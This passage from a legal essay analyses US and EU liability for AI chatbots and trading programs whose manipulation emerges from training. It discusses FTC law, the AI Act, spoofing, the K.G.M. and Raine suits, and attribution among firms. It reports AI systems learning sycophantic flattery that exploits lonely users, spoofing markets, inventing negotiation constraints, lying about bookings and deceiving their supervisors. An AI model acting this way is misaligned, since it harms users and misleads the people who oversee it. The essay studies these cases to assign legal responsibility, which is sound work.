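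By statute, the FTC can find a practice unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A small loss to each of many people can be substantial, so the FTC could add up the fees for subscriptions that the chatbot sold by making users feel guilty. Users cannot easily avoid an influence they do not notice. But under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, emotional harm does not ordinarily make a practice unfair, so the friendships that users neglected would count for much less than the fees they paid.

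The FTC can order a firm to stop a practice without proving that anyone intended it, but getting customers' money back is harder. In *AMG Capital Management* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the provision the FTC had long used to obtain refunds in court did not authorize them. Unless the firm broke a more specific rule, the FTC now generally has to win an administrative order first, then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the practice was dishonest or fraudulent. A company whose chatbot manipulated people in ways that nobody noticed might therefore have to change the chatbot but could keep the revenue. Individuals cannot sue under the FTC Act and have to rely on state law or injury claims.

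### When every customer sees a different pitch

Lauren Willis, a US consumer-law scholar, argues in *Deception by Design* (2020) that personalized, automatically optimized selling defeats the usual ways of proving deception. If automated testing finds a deceptive design that no employee devised, there will be no memo from a manager proposing to mislead anyone.

Losing evidence of intent matters even though intent is not part of the test. When a seller has only implied a claim, the FTC can infer that the claim was material from proof that the seller meant to convey it. Without that proof, the FTC has to show what customers understood and why it mattered to them.

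The reasonable-consumer test is also difficult to apply when a system shows each customer a different page, chosen for that person's habits and perhaps their current mood. The test assumes that a judge can look at an advertisement and imagine how an ordinary person would read it, but here there is no common advertisement. The FTC's rule about targeted groups helps when the target is older people or children, but it helps less when the system has found a group that has no name, such as people who type short messages late at night.

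A survey can miss the problem for the same reason. If a subscription service misleads only 2 percent of its customers about the price, a random survey could show that 98 percent understood it.

Willis would judge firms by what their customers understand. Firms would have to design their marketing to inform people, and check that customers know what they are buying with the same kind of continuous testing that firms now use to raise sales. This suits unintended deception because the customers' mistaken beliefs are the evidence, so nobody has to explain how the system produced them. For the test to work, someone would have to sample customers according to how the system had treated them, and someone independent would have to write the questions, since a firm could train its system to elicit the right answers from customers.

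A test of understanding is less useful against flattery. A lonely user may know what her subscription costs, when it renews and how to cancel, and still keep paying because the chatbot has made her feel guilty about leaving. A regulator would also have to ask whether customers later regret their purchases, or whether the people the chatbot flatters most stay longest.

### Learning programs in financial markets

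Financial regulators have dealt with manipulation for much longer, and Carroll and colleagues noted that the US and the UK treat intent differently. Suppose a bank trains a trading program to maximize profit. The program learns that when it places large buy orders, other traders expect the price to rise and bid more. It then sells to them at the higher price and cancels its buy orders, a practice known as spoofing.

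US derivatives law defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before the trade takes place. The main anti-fraud provision for shares requires scienter, which the Supreme Court has described as an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. Many lower courts also accept recklessness. If nobody at the bank knew what the program had learned, a prosecutor or regulator would struggle to prove either intent to cancel or scienter.

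Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which the UK kept after Brexit, an order can be manipulative if it gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. The bank's cancelled orders would meet that test whatever anyone there intended. Purpose is still relevant to the bank's defence, but the bank would have to prove both that its reasons were legitimate and that its conduct followed a market practice the regulator accepts. Criminal prosecution in the EU and the UK generally still requires a guilty state of mind.

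In *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets*, Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl (2021) argue that trading programs that learn could learn to manipulate markets and collude tacitly without direction from the people who run them. They conclude that the opacity of some of these programs can undermine market-abuse laws that rely on traditional tests of liability, including intent and causation, and they propose principles for reform.

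Their point about causation matters for any effect-based rule, because a regulator who no longer has to prove intent must still show that a particular program moved the price. This is easier to show in trading than the equivalent is in conversation. Exchanges record every order and cancellation to a fraction of a second, and investigators can compare a false signal about demand with the program's genuine orders, but there is no similar record of what a lonely user would have decided if the chatbot had been candid.

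### Ordinary persuasion

The main objection to effect-based rules is that all persuasion aims to affect what people do. A charity appeal, a good teacher and an advertisement for running shoes all lead people to decisions they would not otherwise have made. If such an effect were enough to break the law, the objection goes, companies would have to make their products dull to comply.

The usual reply is that the rules have thresholds. The AI Act prohibits a technique only if it appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The AI that raised more for charity than professional canvassers would probably be lawful, because giving people more information ordinarily helps them decide. Recital 29 of the Act also states that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves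 harmful manipulation.

The harm threshold alone excludes many practices from the ban. The European Commission would permit a therapeutic chatbot to use subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking, because the discomfort is temporary and their health improves. It would also permit security training that tricks employees with fake phishing messages. These exclusions address the worry that the ban covers too much, but the threshold may also make it cover too little. Under the Commission's guidelines, the effect on each individual must always be material and significant. A chatbot that manipulated a million people into overpaying by €5 each would therefore probably not breach Article 5(1)(a), even though it would take €5 million in total.

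Consumer law would work better in that case, because the EU directive has no such threshold and the FTC can add small losses together. Without a threshold, consumer law has to separate persuasion from manipulation by the standards of professional diligence and how an average or reasonable consumer would react. The directive also expressly allows exaggerated advertising claims that nobody is meant to take literally. These standards are vague, but courts have applied them to human salespeople for many years without prohibiting advertising.

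The thresholds therefore answer most of the objection, though they do not tell a company in advance whether its product will cross them. Under the guidelines, a companion chatbot that becomes more engaging by seeming human is lawful if it is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. Their examples of significant harm include a companion that uses similar human-like features and emotional cues to make users dependent, and that may contribute to suicidal behaviour. A company could release a chatbot hoping for the first result and get the second, and it would find out only by checking how the chatbot affects its heaviest users.

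## Negligence and defective design

Enforcing the rules against misleading and manipulative practices is mostly up to regulators, and their orders may not compensate the injured person. Someone harmed by a chatbot can also sue the company in tort, the branch of law that makes people pay for injuries they wrongfully cause. The two main claims are negligence and product liability, and neither requires proof that the company intended the harm.

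### What a claimant has to prove

In negligence, the claimant must show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused harm of a kind the law compensates. In strict product liability, she must show that a defect in the product injured her, and the company can lose even if it was careful. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* traces the California version to Justice Roger Traynor, who thought manufacturers should bear the cost of injuries because the injured are "powerless to protect themselves". A product can be defective because it was badly made, badly designed or sold without adequate warnings, though the first matters little for software because every copy is the same.

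| | Negligence | Strict liability: design | Strict liability: warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did the company take reasonable care? | Was the design too dangerous? | Did users need a warning they didn't get? |
| Foreseeability | Harm of that kind was reasonably foreseeable. | Many states count only foreseeable risks. California lets a jury judge the design in hindsight. | The company knew of the risk, or could have learned of it from the science of the time. |
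| Safer alternative | Evidence of what care required | Many states demand one. In California it is one factor among several. | A clearer or more prominent warning |
| Causation | Carelessness was a substantial factor in the harm. | The defect was a substantial factor. | A warning would have changed what somebody did. |

Duty is usually the easy part if the chatbot might lead someone to injure herself, because US law ordinarily expects reasonable care from anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm. To explain what reasonable care demands, US courts often use a comparison that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A precaution is required if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

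*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a companion chatbot has a million users, each with an 8-in-a-million chance per year of an injury costing $1 million. Testing the chatbot on simulated lonely users and retraining it would cost $2 million a year and cut that chance to 3 in a million. The precaution would prevent five injuries:

1,000,000 × (8 − 3) / 1,000,000 × $1 million = $5 million

Spending $2 million to avoid $5 million of harm is worthwhile, so reasonable care requires it. It would not require a further $2 million precaution that prevented only one more injury. If the company took only the first precaution, it would owe nothing in negligence to the three people its chatbot still injured.

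The burden also includes what other users lose. If retraining made the chatbot refuse helpful conversations worth $4 million to the people having them, the total cost would be $6 million, and the company could decline to retrain it without being negligent. Much of the argument in a real case would therefore be about how valuable an engaging chatbot is to the users it doesn't harm. Juries seldom do this arithmetic, since judges normally ask them what a reasonably careful company would have done.

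A safer alternative is harder to identify for trained behaviour than for a car, where an engineer can propose moving the fuel tank. Nobody designed the flattery, so the claimant has to find fault with an earlier choice, such as the reward, the training data or the decision not to run certain tests. Sometimes the model's previous version will serve as the alternative, as when OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days. But the alternative must be one that would have prevented the injury, and a fix may only change the form of the manipulation, as filtering the training data did with the booking chatbot. An expert witness might have to retrain the model to find out whether a proposed fix works, and only the company would have the training data.

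California law eases this problem for a user who has never seen the training records. A claimant there can prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, she can show that the design caused her injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

Causation will often decide the case. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 lonely people become seriously depressed in a year, and 15 of every 1,000 comparable people who use the chatbot do. The chatbot accounts for 5 of those 15 cases, so there is only about a one-in-three chance that it caused a particular user's depression. Some US courts will not accept statistics alone as proof unless the risk has at least doubled. In those courts, the claimant would also need evidence about herself, which her chatbot conversations may provide.

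These claims mainly compensate physical injury and damage to property. Courts limit claims for distress alone, and generally do not let customers use either claim to recover money lost on a disappointing product. The lonely user who neglected her friends and paid for a longer subscription would probably recover little, but a user who became clinically ill would have a better claim. The traveller with no ticket would do better under contract or consumer law.

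### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

The first US trial over social media addiction to reach a jury ended in Los Angeles on 25 March 2026. The claimant, K.G.M., was 20 and had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at eleven. According to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), her lawyers argued that infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters had addicted her as a child and contributed to her depression and body dysmorphia. They based their case on these features rather than on what other people had posted.

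Judge Carolyn Kuhl ruled in 2023 that social media platforms are not "products" under product liability law, so the jury considered only negligence, including negligent failure to warn. News reports that the jury found the apps to be defective products are imprecise.

In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), Judge Kuhl refused to end K.G.M.'s case against Meta before trial. Meta argued that infinite scroll had only led K.G.M. to content, and that any harm came from the content itself. Kuhl replied that a feature can itself cause harm by driving someone to keep watching, and left the cause of K.G.M.'s illness to the jury. Meta also argued that a warning would have made no difference, because K.G.M. never read the terms of service. But K.G.M.'s expert had proposed large, prominent warnings, and her mother testified that she would never have given her daughter a phone if she had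 known of the dangers.

The jury answered yes to all seven questions about Meta in Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026). It found that Meta had been negligent in designing or operating Instagram, that Meta had failed to give an adequate warning that a reasonable platform would have given, and that each of these failures was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. The jury split 10–2 on negligence and 9–3 on damages, according to Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design*. A California civil verdict requires nine votes out of twelve.

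K.G.M. received $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta had to pay 70 percent of the total, or $4.2 million, and YouTube the remaining $1.8 million.

### Negligence, malice and knowledge

The jury had to decide, among other questions, whether Meta knew or reasonably should have known of the danger. Either was enough, so the jury's answer doesn't establish that Meta knew. A company whose chatbot had learned to manipulate children without anyone noticing could lose on the same questions if a careful company would have noticed.

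Punitive damages also required clear and convincing evidence of "malice, oppression, or fraud", which the jury found against each company on a second *Verdict Form*. In California, malice means either an intention to injure or despicable conduct carried on with willful and conscious disregard for other people's safety. For a corporation, an officer, director or managing agent must have had that state of mind. The jury could therefore find malice without believing that any executive intended to harm children.

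The evidence included internal documents about attracting young users. One memo showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although the minimum age was 13. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified that young users' safety had always been a priority. When Kuhl later upheld the punitive award, she found substantial evidence of "a willful and conscious disregard" for minors' rights and safety, according to Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a press release from lawyers on K.G.M.'s side.

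Carelessness was thus enough for half the damages, but the other half required awareness. This partly corrects the incentive the Nessie ruling created not to check what a program is doing, because failing to check can itself be negligent. But ignorance still protects a company from punitive damages, which could far exceed the compensation in a case with worse injuries.

K.G.M. differs from the hypothetical chatbot case because people at Meta and YouTube chose infinite scroll and autoplay, while nobody at the chatbot company chose flattery. The harm in K.G.M. was therefore not quite emergent. The jury's question about "design or operation" seems broad enough to include choosing a reward and leaving the resulting system running, but K.G.M.'s lawyers did not have to rely on that reading.

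### After the verdict

On 9 June, Kuhl denied the companies' motions for a new trial (Insurance Journal, 2026). MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026) reports that she found ample evidence for the verdict and the punitive damages. The companies were still fighting the verdict in July, according to So's *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict* (2026). The jury's verdict would not bind other courts even if it stood, but lawyers use such test cases to estimate what similar suits are worth, and about 2,000 were pending when the jury decided this one. Meta settled the second Los Angeles test case on 30 October, during jury selection, leaving Snap as the only defendant, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*.

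Claimants are also trying to establish strict liability. Daily Journal's *Social media plaintiff's counsel make 2nd try at strict liability claim* describes an attempt on behalf of a Florida minor, after Kuhl rejected such claims by Californians. A federal court hearing parallel cases has been more receptive. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2024), it partly rejected the companies' "all or nothing" argument that platforms are not products, and let some defective design claims proceed.

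The largest payment so far came from a different kind of case. On 26 August 2026, eight days into a federal trial, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle claims by 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Deese (2026), in *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms*, reports that Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if its rivals adopt similar protections. A separate settlement with Texas brings the total to roughly $18 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

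The states sued under consumer-protection and child-privacy laws, so the settlement is not a precedent on negligence, but its terms list alternative designs. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 am, and only a parent can lift either. Meta must stop showing these users how many likes a post has, offer them an unpersonalized feed, and accept an independent auditor. The time limits work even if nobody can explain why the feed holds a child's attention. The unpersonalized feed addresses learned behaviour more directly, because it switches off the system that learns what keeps a particular teenager scrolling.

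The settlement still needed a court's approval when the parties announced it. The privacy group EPIC notes in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) that the settlement does not directly affect suits by individuals and school districts.

### Suits against chatbot companies

No court appears to have found a chatbot's design defective after a trial. The most informative ruling came early in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. She alleged that the app had drawn him into a dependent relationship with a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas or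 expressions in it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any court decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death.

*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns Adam Raine, who died by suicide in April 2025 at 16. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, his parents allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death. They say his use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. They sue for strict liability, negligence and unfair competition, among other claims, and blame GPT-4o's memory, human-like manner and sycophancy. They also allege that OpenAI had earlier required ChatGPT to refuse outright to discuss self-harm, but then instructed it to stay in the conversation.

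Adam Raine's parents call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". Their strict-liability and negligence claims don't require proof that the choices were deliberate, but such proof could support punitive damages. He died about two weeks before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew for sycophancy. OpenAI's admissions about that update are therefore only indirect evidence about the version he used, and the earlier version that OpenAI restored wouldn't help his parents show that a safer alternative existed.

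California has coordinated many of the suits against OpenAI in one San Francisco proceeding, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents claimants, filed three suits in October and expected them to become part of this proceeding. One concerns a 15-year-old who died by suicide and, according to the suit, had no history of mental illness. In the other two, adults allege that months of conversations led to psychosis.

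*Lyons v. OpenAI*, a separate suit in federal court, concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in August 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his belief that people close to him were trying to kill him. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that on 13 April Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case or pause it in favour of the state proceedings. He did not decide whether OpenAI was liable. One of his reasons, which bears on foreseeability, was that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the particular risks the defendant knew about, and those may differ between a user harming himself and harming someone else. Evidence that a company knew its chatbot made users dependent might therefore be of little help to a claimant whose relative became violent.

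States have also begun to sue OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states filed separate but largely identical suits on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. They also cite its models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was working to manipulate users and build dependency. The main allegation depends on what OpenAI told the public, so the states might win on it without proving why a model flattered anyone.

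California's attorney general sued in November, also alleging deceptive safety claims, and called OpenAI a "public nuisance", as KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares. When California counties and cities used this theory against lead paint makers, an appeal court relied on evidence that the makers had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous. What OpenAI knew could therefore matter in this case too. All these state claims are still allegations.

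### Misuse and the user's own history

In November 2025, OpenAI filed an answer to the Raine suit that blamed Adam Raine's misuse of ChatGPT. It pointed to terms that barred minors from using the service without a parent's consent, and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Misuse is a weak defence if the company could have expected it. The verdict form in K.G.M.'s case referred to use by a minor "in a reasonably foreseeable manner", and the jury found against Meta although she had joined Instagram below its minimum age. A company can similarly foresee that a teenager will confide in a homework tool, regardless of its terms. A jury may still reduce the damages if the user was partly at fault.

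Defendants also argue that the user was already ill. Meta and Google pointed to abuse at home described in K.G.M.'s records, and to a therapist who never recorded social media as a cause. Waughn (2026) explains that a defendant can be liable without being the only cause of an injury, if its conduct was a substantial factor. Under a long-standing rule, a defendant is also liable when the victim's existing vulnerability makes the injury worse, so someone who carelessly knocks down a person with a fragile skull must pay for the fracture. But the company does not owe damages for illness the user would have suffered anyway.

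If a real chatbot learned to single out susceptible users, as the one trained by Williams and colleagues did, a user's earlier loneliness or depression would help explain why it manipulated her. A company that raised this defence would be citing a trait that its own system had learned to exploit.

### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents US courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what others post. K.G.M.'s lawyers avoided it by suing over features rather than posts, and Kuhl accepted that distinction both before and after the trial. The law firm Hollingsworth LLP cites a 2026 Massachusetts decision against Meta in support of the same theory. The R Street Institute, a think tank, argues in *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* that the theory matters even if a higher court overturns the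 verdict, because it lets future claimants avoid the usual obstacles.

A chatbot company has a weaker claim to this protection because its own system composes the replies. A new sentence telling a lonely user that nobody else understands her is hard to describe as another person's post, though the company could argue that the model only rearranges what other people wrote.

The constitutional right to free speech may be the stronger defence. Kuhl rejected it for social media because endless scrolling affects how people use a platform whatever they are looking at. With a chatbot, the harm comes from the words themselves. If a jury can call flattery a design defect, a company may be held liable for it and might respond by making its product say less about difficult subjects. The judge in Garcia's case was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, and the settlement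 left the question open.

When the harm comes from a chatbot's tendency, such as sycophancy, a court could require the company to test for that tendency and correct the reward used in training without deciding which opinions the chatbot may express. Damages for one sentence about the meaning of life would be harder to justify. A claim based on training and testing therefore has better prospects than one based on a particular reply, although the particular replies will be what moves a jury.

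### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, defines software, including AI systems, as a product, a question on which American judges have disagreed. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. It may also cover a model released earlier if a later update, or the model's own continued learning, substantially modifies the model.

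A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but she doesn't have to prove fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take into account its reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of the group it is meant for, and any ability to keep learning after release. The directive's recitals add that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm the behaviour causes, which is about as close as any legislation comes to describing emergent manipulation.

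The directive also makes claims easier to prove. If a claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions. In most member states, it can also escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence would be difficult for the manufacturer of a new chatbot, because researchers have already published experiments in which training on approval produced manipulation.

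Recoverable harms are limited to death, personal injury (including medically recognized damage to psychological health), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. The list omits purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination, which other laws may cover. A user could therefore claim for diagnosed depression, but not for lost friendships or unwanted fees alone.

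A chatbot company might also argue that it supplied information, which the directive does not count as a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. It held, under the previous directive, that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Unlike a newspaper, a chatbot is software, but the courts have not yet decided whether a chatbot's bad advice is a defect or only bad information.

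### Objective standards in place of mental states

Negligence and product liability assess conduct or products, so they can apply even if a system has no mind. Ayres and Balkin propose extending this approach to every area where the law now requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human. A firm that designs or runs an AI program should, in their view, be liable there if it failed to act reasonably. Where the law already sets a stricter standard, that standard would stay. For example, a firm that used AI to manage clients' money would owe them the same high duty of care as a human adviser.

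Ayres and Balkin begin with why the law considers people's states of mind. In US law, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The rule leaves some lies unpunished so that honest speakers aren't frightened into silence. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court similarly held that a state can't punish a person for making threats unless that person had some awareness of the threatening nature of the words. Ayres and Balkin see no reason to extend this protection to an AI program, because it has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear.

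Their main example is a language model that invents crimes and attributes them to a real person. They prefer to compare the model to a defectively designed product rather than a careless journalist, because the model doesn't investigate anything. The designer would have to choose training material with care, filter harmful output, test the model and keep it up to date. The designer would also have to warn users, though a warning would not excuse a bad design, and would be responsible for foreseeable misuse. In the case of the chatbot that flatters lonely users, a court applying these duties would examine the reward and the release tests, and the company's lack of bad intentions would be irrelevant.

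One objection is that, even if the program cannot fear liability, a company that might have to pay for any careless falsehood could make its model refuse to discuss public figures. Users would then lose accurate answers along with false ones. Ayres and Balkin reply that the law does not excuse malicious speakers just because people want to hear them, so listeners' interests cannot justify a test based on the program's state of mind. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the protection for honest mistakes about public figures exists partly for the audience's sake, and the audience has the same interest when the mistake comes from a machine.

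The proposal also treats people and programs differently. If an employee makes a false statement about a politician after careless research, the employer may escape liability because nobody knew it was false. If the employer's chatbot makes the same statement because of careless testing, the employer is liable. Ayres and Balkin want to stop firms from lowering their duties by replacing people with software, but in this case replacing the employee would raise the firm's duty. Scale might justify the stricter duty, since one flawed model can repeat an error to millions of people. It is harder to defend in criminal law, where the public understands a conviction for a deliberate offence to mean that someone acted deliberately.

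Gervais and Nay take the opposite approach. They point to experiments in which AI agents persist in goals and form strategies that nobody gave them, and propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. The system would not become a legal person, and the law would still attribute its conduct to someone else. This could allow courts to keep applying rules that depend on intention, but the evidence would be uncertain, because the results of tests for inferring intention from behaviour vary with the expert's model of the situation. It would usually be easier for an injured user to prove that the company had failed to test for flattery.

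*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to obey the law, which could prevent harm that a lawsuit can only compensate. How useful this is against manipulation depends on whether the rule is clear enough for an agent to follow. An agent can check whether a booking exists before announcing it, but it has no comparable check for whether it has made a user too dependent.

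In *The Developing Law of AI*, Kaminski raises a broader worry about objective standards. She warns that treating AI law as risk regulation "comes with baggage", though she is not responding to Ayres and Balkin. Hand's comparison shows some of the difficulty. It works well for injuries that a court can count and price, but a company can satisfy it while knowingly leaving some people to be hurt, because preventing the last few injuries would cost too much. A company might also leave out a harm that has no obvious price, such as the loss of a friendship that a lonely user let lapse.

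## Which person or firm answers for the system

A claim for negligence or a defective product needs a defendant. In the example so far, one company chose the reward for the chatbot that flatters lonely users, trained it and sold the subscriptions. But many chatbots reach users through several firms, and each firm can blame another. A court then has to decide whose conduct the chatbot's behaviour counts as, which is the question of attribution.

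### One conversation and four parties

Suppose a laboratory trains a general language model and rents it out. A second firm adapts the model into a companion by training it on users' thumbs-up ratings. A third firm asks for a version that keeps people talking longer and sells it as an app. A user mentions that she may spend the weekend with her sister. The companion replies that her sister has never really understood her. She stays at home, talks to the app for most of the weekend and pays for a year in advance.

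| | Laboratory | Adapting firm | App company | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of objective | Trained a general-purpose assistant | Chose approval ratings as the reward | Set the target of longer conversations | Wanted company |
| Ability to observe | Sees its own tests, and perhaps traffic on its servers | Saw the rated conversations during training | Holds every conversation and complaint | Sees her own conversations but no wider pattern |
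| Ability to stop it | Can cut off access, unless it published the model for download | Can retrain the companion | Can change the companion's instructions or close the app | Can log off |
| Profit | A fee for each use | A fee for the adaptation | The subscription | None |

The adapting firm chose the reward that trained the companion to exploit loneliness, but it may never have seen this conversation. The app company did none of the training, but it could have noticed the pattern and stopped it sooner than anyone else. The user could have logged off, but she could not have known that the companion made similar remarks to other lonely people.

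Hilbert bases a theory of responsibility on a chain like this one, with five layers: the choice of objective, training, deployment, the user's instructions and continuing care after release. Developers answer for the system's general tendencies and known failings. Deployers answer for the audience they choose, the safeguards they set and the promises they make. Users answer for what they ask the system to do and for ignoring warnings. At each layer, a court would ask whether the party made the relevant choice, whether that choice caused a foreseeable category of harm, and what share of the loss the party should bear.

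How responsibility is divided depends on the facts. Hilbert imagines a chatbot that receives a prompt about a school shooting and then searches for a map of a particular school and for nearby gun shops. If the company that built the chat interface had removed the memory between turns and added no safeguards, responsibility would shift from the model's developer towards that company.

The theory makes it hard for a firm to say that the system acted alone, because every layer contains somebody's decision. But since everyone in the chain intended something, intention alone cannot determine who should pay. That depends mostly on whether the harm was foreseeable and whether reasonable precautions were taken, which are familiar questions in negligence law. Hilbert, who has given expert testimony in lawsuits over social media algorithms and AI, also proposes that courts presume a defect when a system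 causes a foreseeable kind of harm. The company would then have to prove that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

### Agents and principals

Agency law has long made one party, the principal, answer for what another, the agent, does on its behalf and with its authority. Under vicarious liability, an employer is also liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) cites an example from the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone. If a tavern's waiter sells a man bad wine that makes him ill, the man can sue the owner, who never ordered that particular sale but gave a general command to sell wine.

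Gervais and Nay apply this reasoning to AI. They describe an AI system as a non-personal agent, meaning it has no legal personality and its conduct is attributed to the people or firms it acts for. A principal who gives an agent wide discretion bears the risk of how the agent uses it, so a broad instruction such as "optimize engagement" increases the firm's legal exposure.

In one of their experiments, pairs of AI agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. The agents regularly invented budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. A business is generally bound by such misrepresentations when a human agent makes them while acting within their authority. By the same reasoning, the false statements of the chatbot that lied about bookings would count as its company's own. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), after a website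 chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

Gervais and Nay argue that the case for treating a system's conduct as intentional is stronger when the system acts on its own initiative, keeps pursuing a goal around obstacles, invites people to rely on it, behaves in ways that nobody can explain afterwards, or works in a sensitive setting, such as one with children. A court might find enough evidence of intent for a civil claim but not for a crime. The companion has several of these features, but they concern the system and its setting, so they do not show which of the three firms is its principal. Gervais and Nay say only that courts should divide responsibility according to what each party shaped or decided.

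A more basic objection is that software cannot be an agent in law. *Operational Agency* points out that agency requires both sides to consent, and software cannot consent. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce similarly concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system. Gervais and Nay reply that US statutes on electronic contracts already hold firms to deals that software made without human review. This is a good answer for contracts, but injury claims are harder because vicarious liability normally holds an employer liable for a wrong the employee committed, and software has no legal duty to breach.

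The supplier of the software can be an agent, though. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued a company whose software screens candidates for employers. *Operational Agency* recounts that in July 2024 a federal court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that the company was the employers' agent, because they had delegated part of their hiring to its tools. The court only refused to dismiss the claims, so Hilbert is wrong to write that the company was held liable. The theory avoids the problem of consent, since a company can agree to act for another. It may not carry over to the companion app, because the claims were brought under discrimination statutes, which expressly cover employers' agents.

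Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, also doubt that a language model can enter a true agency relationship. They describe two claims based on the principal's own carelessness, negligent selection for failing to check an agent properly before using it and negligent supervision for failing to monitor it afterwards. The app company, for example, might have chosen the companion without testing it on lonely users, or might never have checked what it was telling them. If an AI agent picks other AI agents to do parts of its task, Gabison and Xian would usually treat a bad choice as the principal's failure to supervise. They add that supervision may be unreliable, because a model can flatter or deceive the person checking it.

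Gabison and Xian often treat the person who gives the system a task, such as a traveller or an online shopper, as its principal. This approach would make the companion's user responsible for supervising a system that was manipulating her. The app company is a better candidate for principal, because it set the target and could change it.

Gabison and Xian also discuss the economic argument that liability should fall on whoever could prevent an accident at the lowest cost. That is often the provider, because users may be unable to find or repair a defect. But providers cannot anticipate every use of their models, so Gabison and Xian recommend that the parties divide the risk by contract once legislators and courts have clarified who is liable. This may work between the laboratory and the app company, but their contract should not decide whether the user can recover her losses, because she had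 no part in negotiating it.

### The comparison with an employee

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority also told businesses in March 2026 that they are responsible for what an AI agent does as they would be for a member of staff, even if another firm supplied it, and that consumer law applies when they use agents to deal with customers. This is compatible with the taskforce's view, because consumer law places its duties directly on the trader. The app company would be responsible for an unlawful remark about the user's sister, whoever had trained the companion.

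In competition law, the comparison leaves a doubt about conduct that nobody could foresee. In *VM Remonts* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered an outside service provider who had helped three rivals bid for the same contract to supply food to schools. The Court confirmed that an employee's anticompetitive conduct counts in principle as the firm's own. A firm answers for an independent contractor only in narrower circumstances:

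- The contractor was in fact working under the firm's direction or control.
- The firm knew of the anticompetitive aims and meant to contribute to them.
- The firm could reasonably have foreseen the conduct and was prepared to accept the risk.

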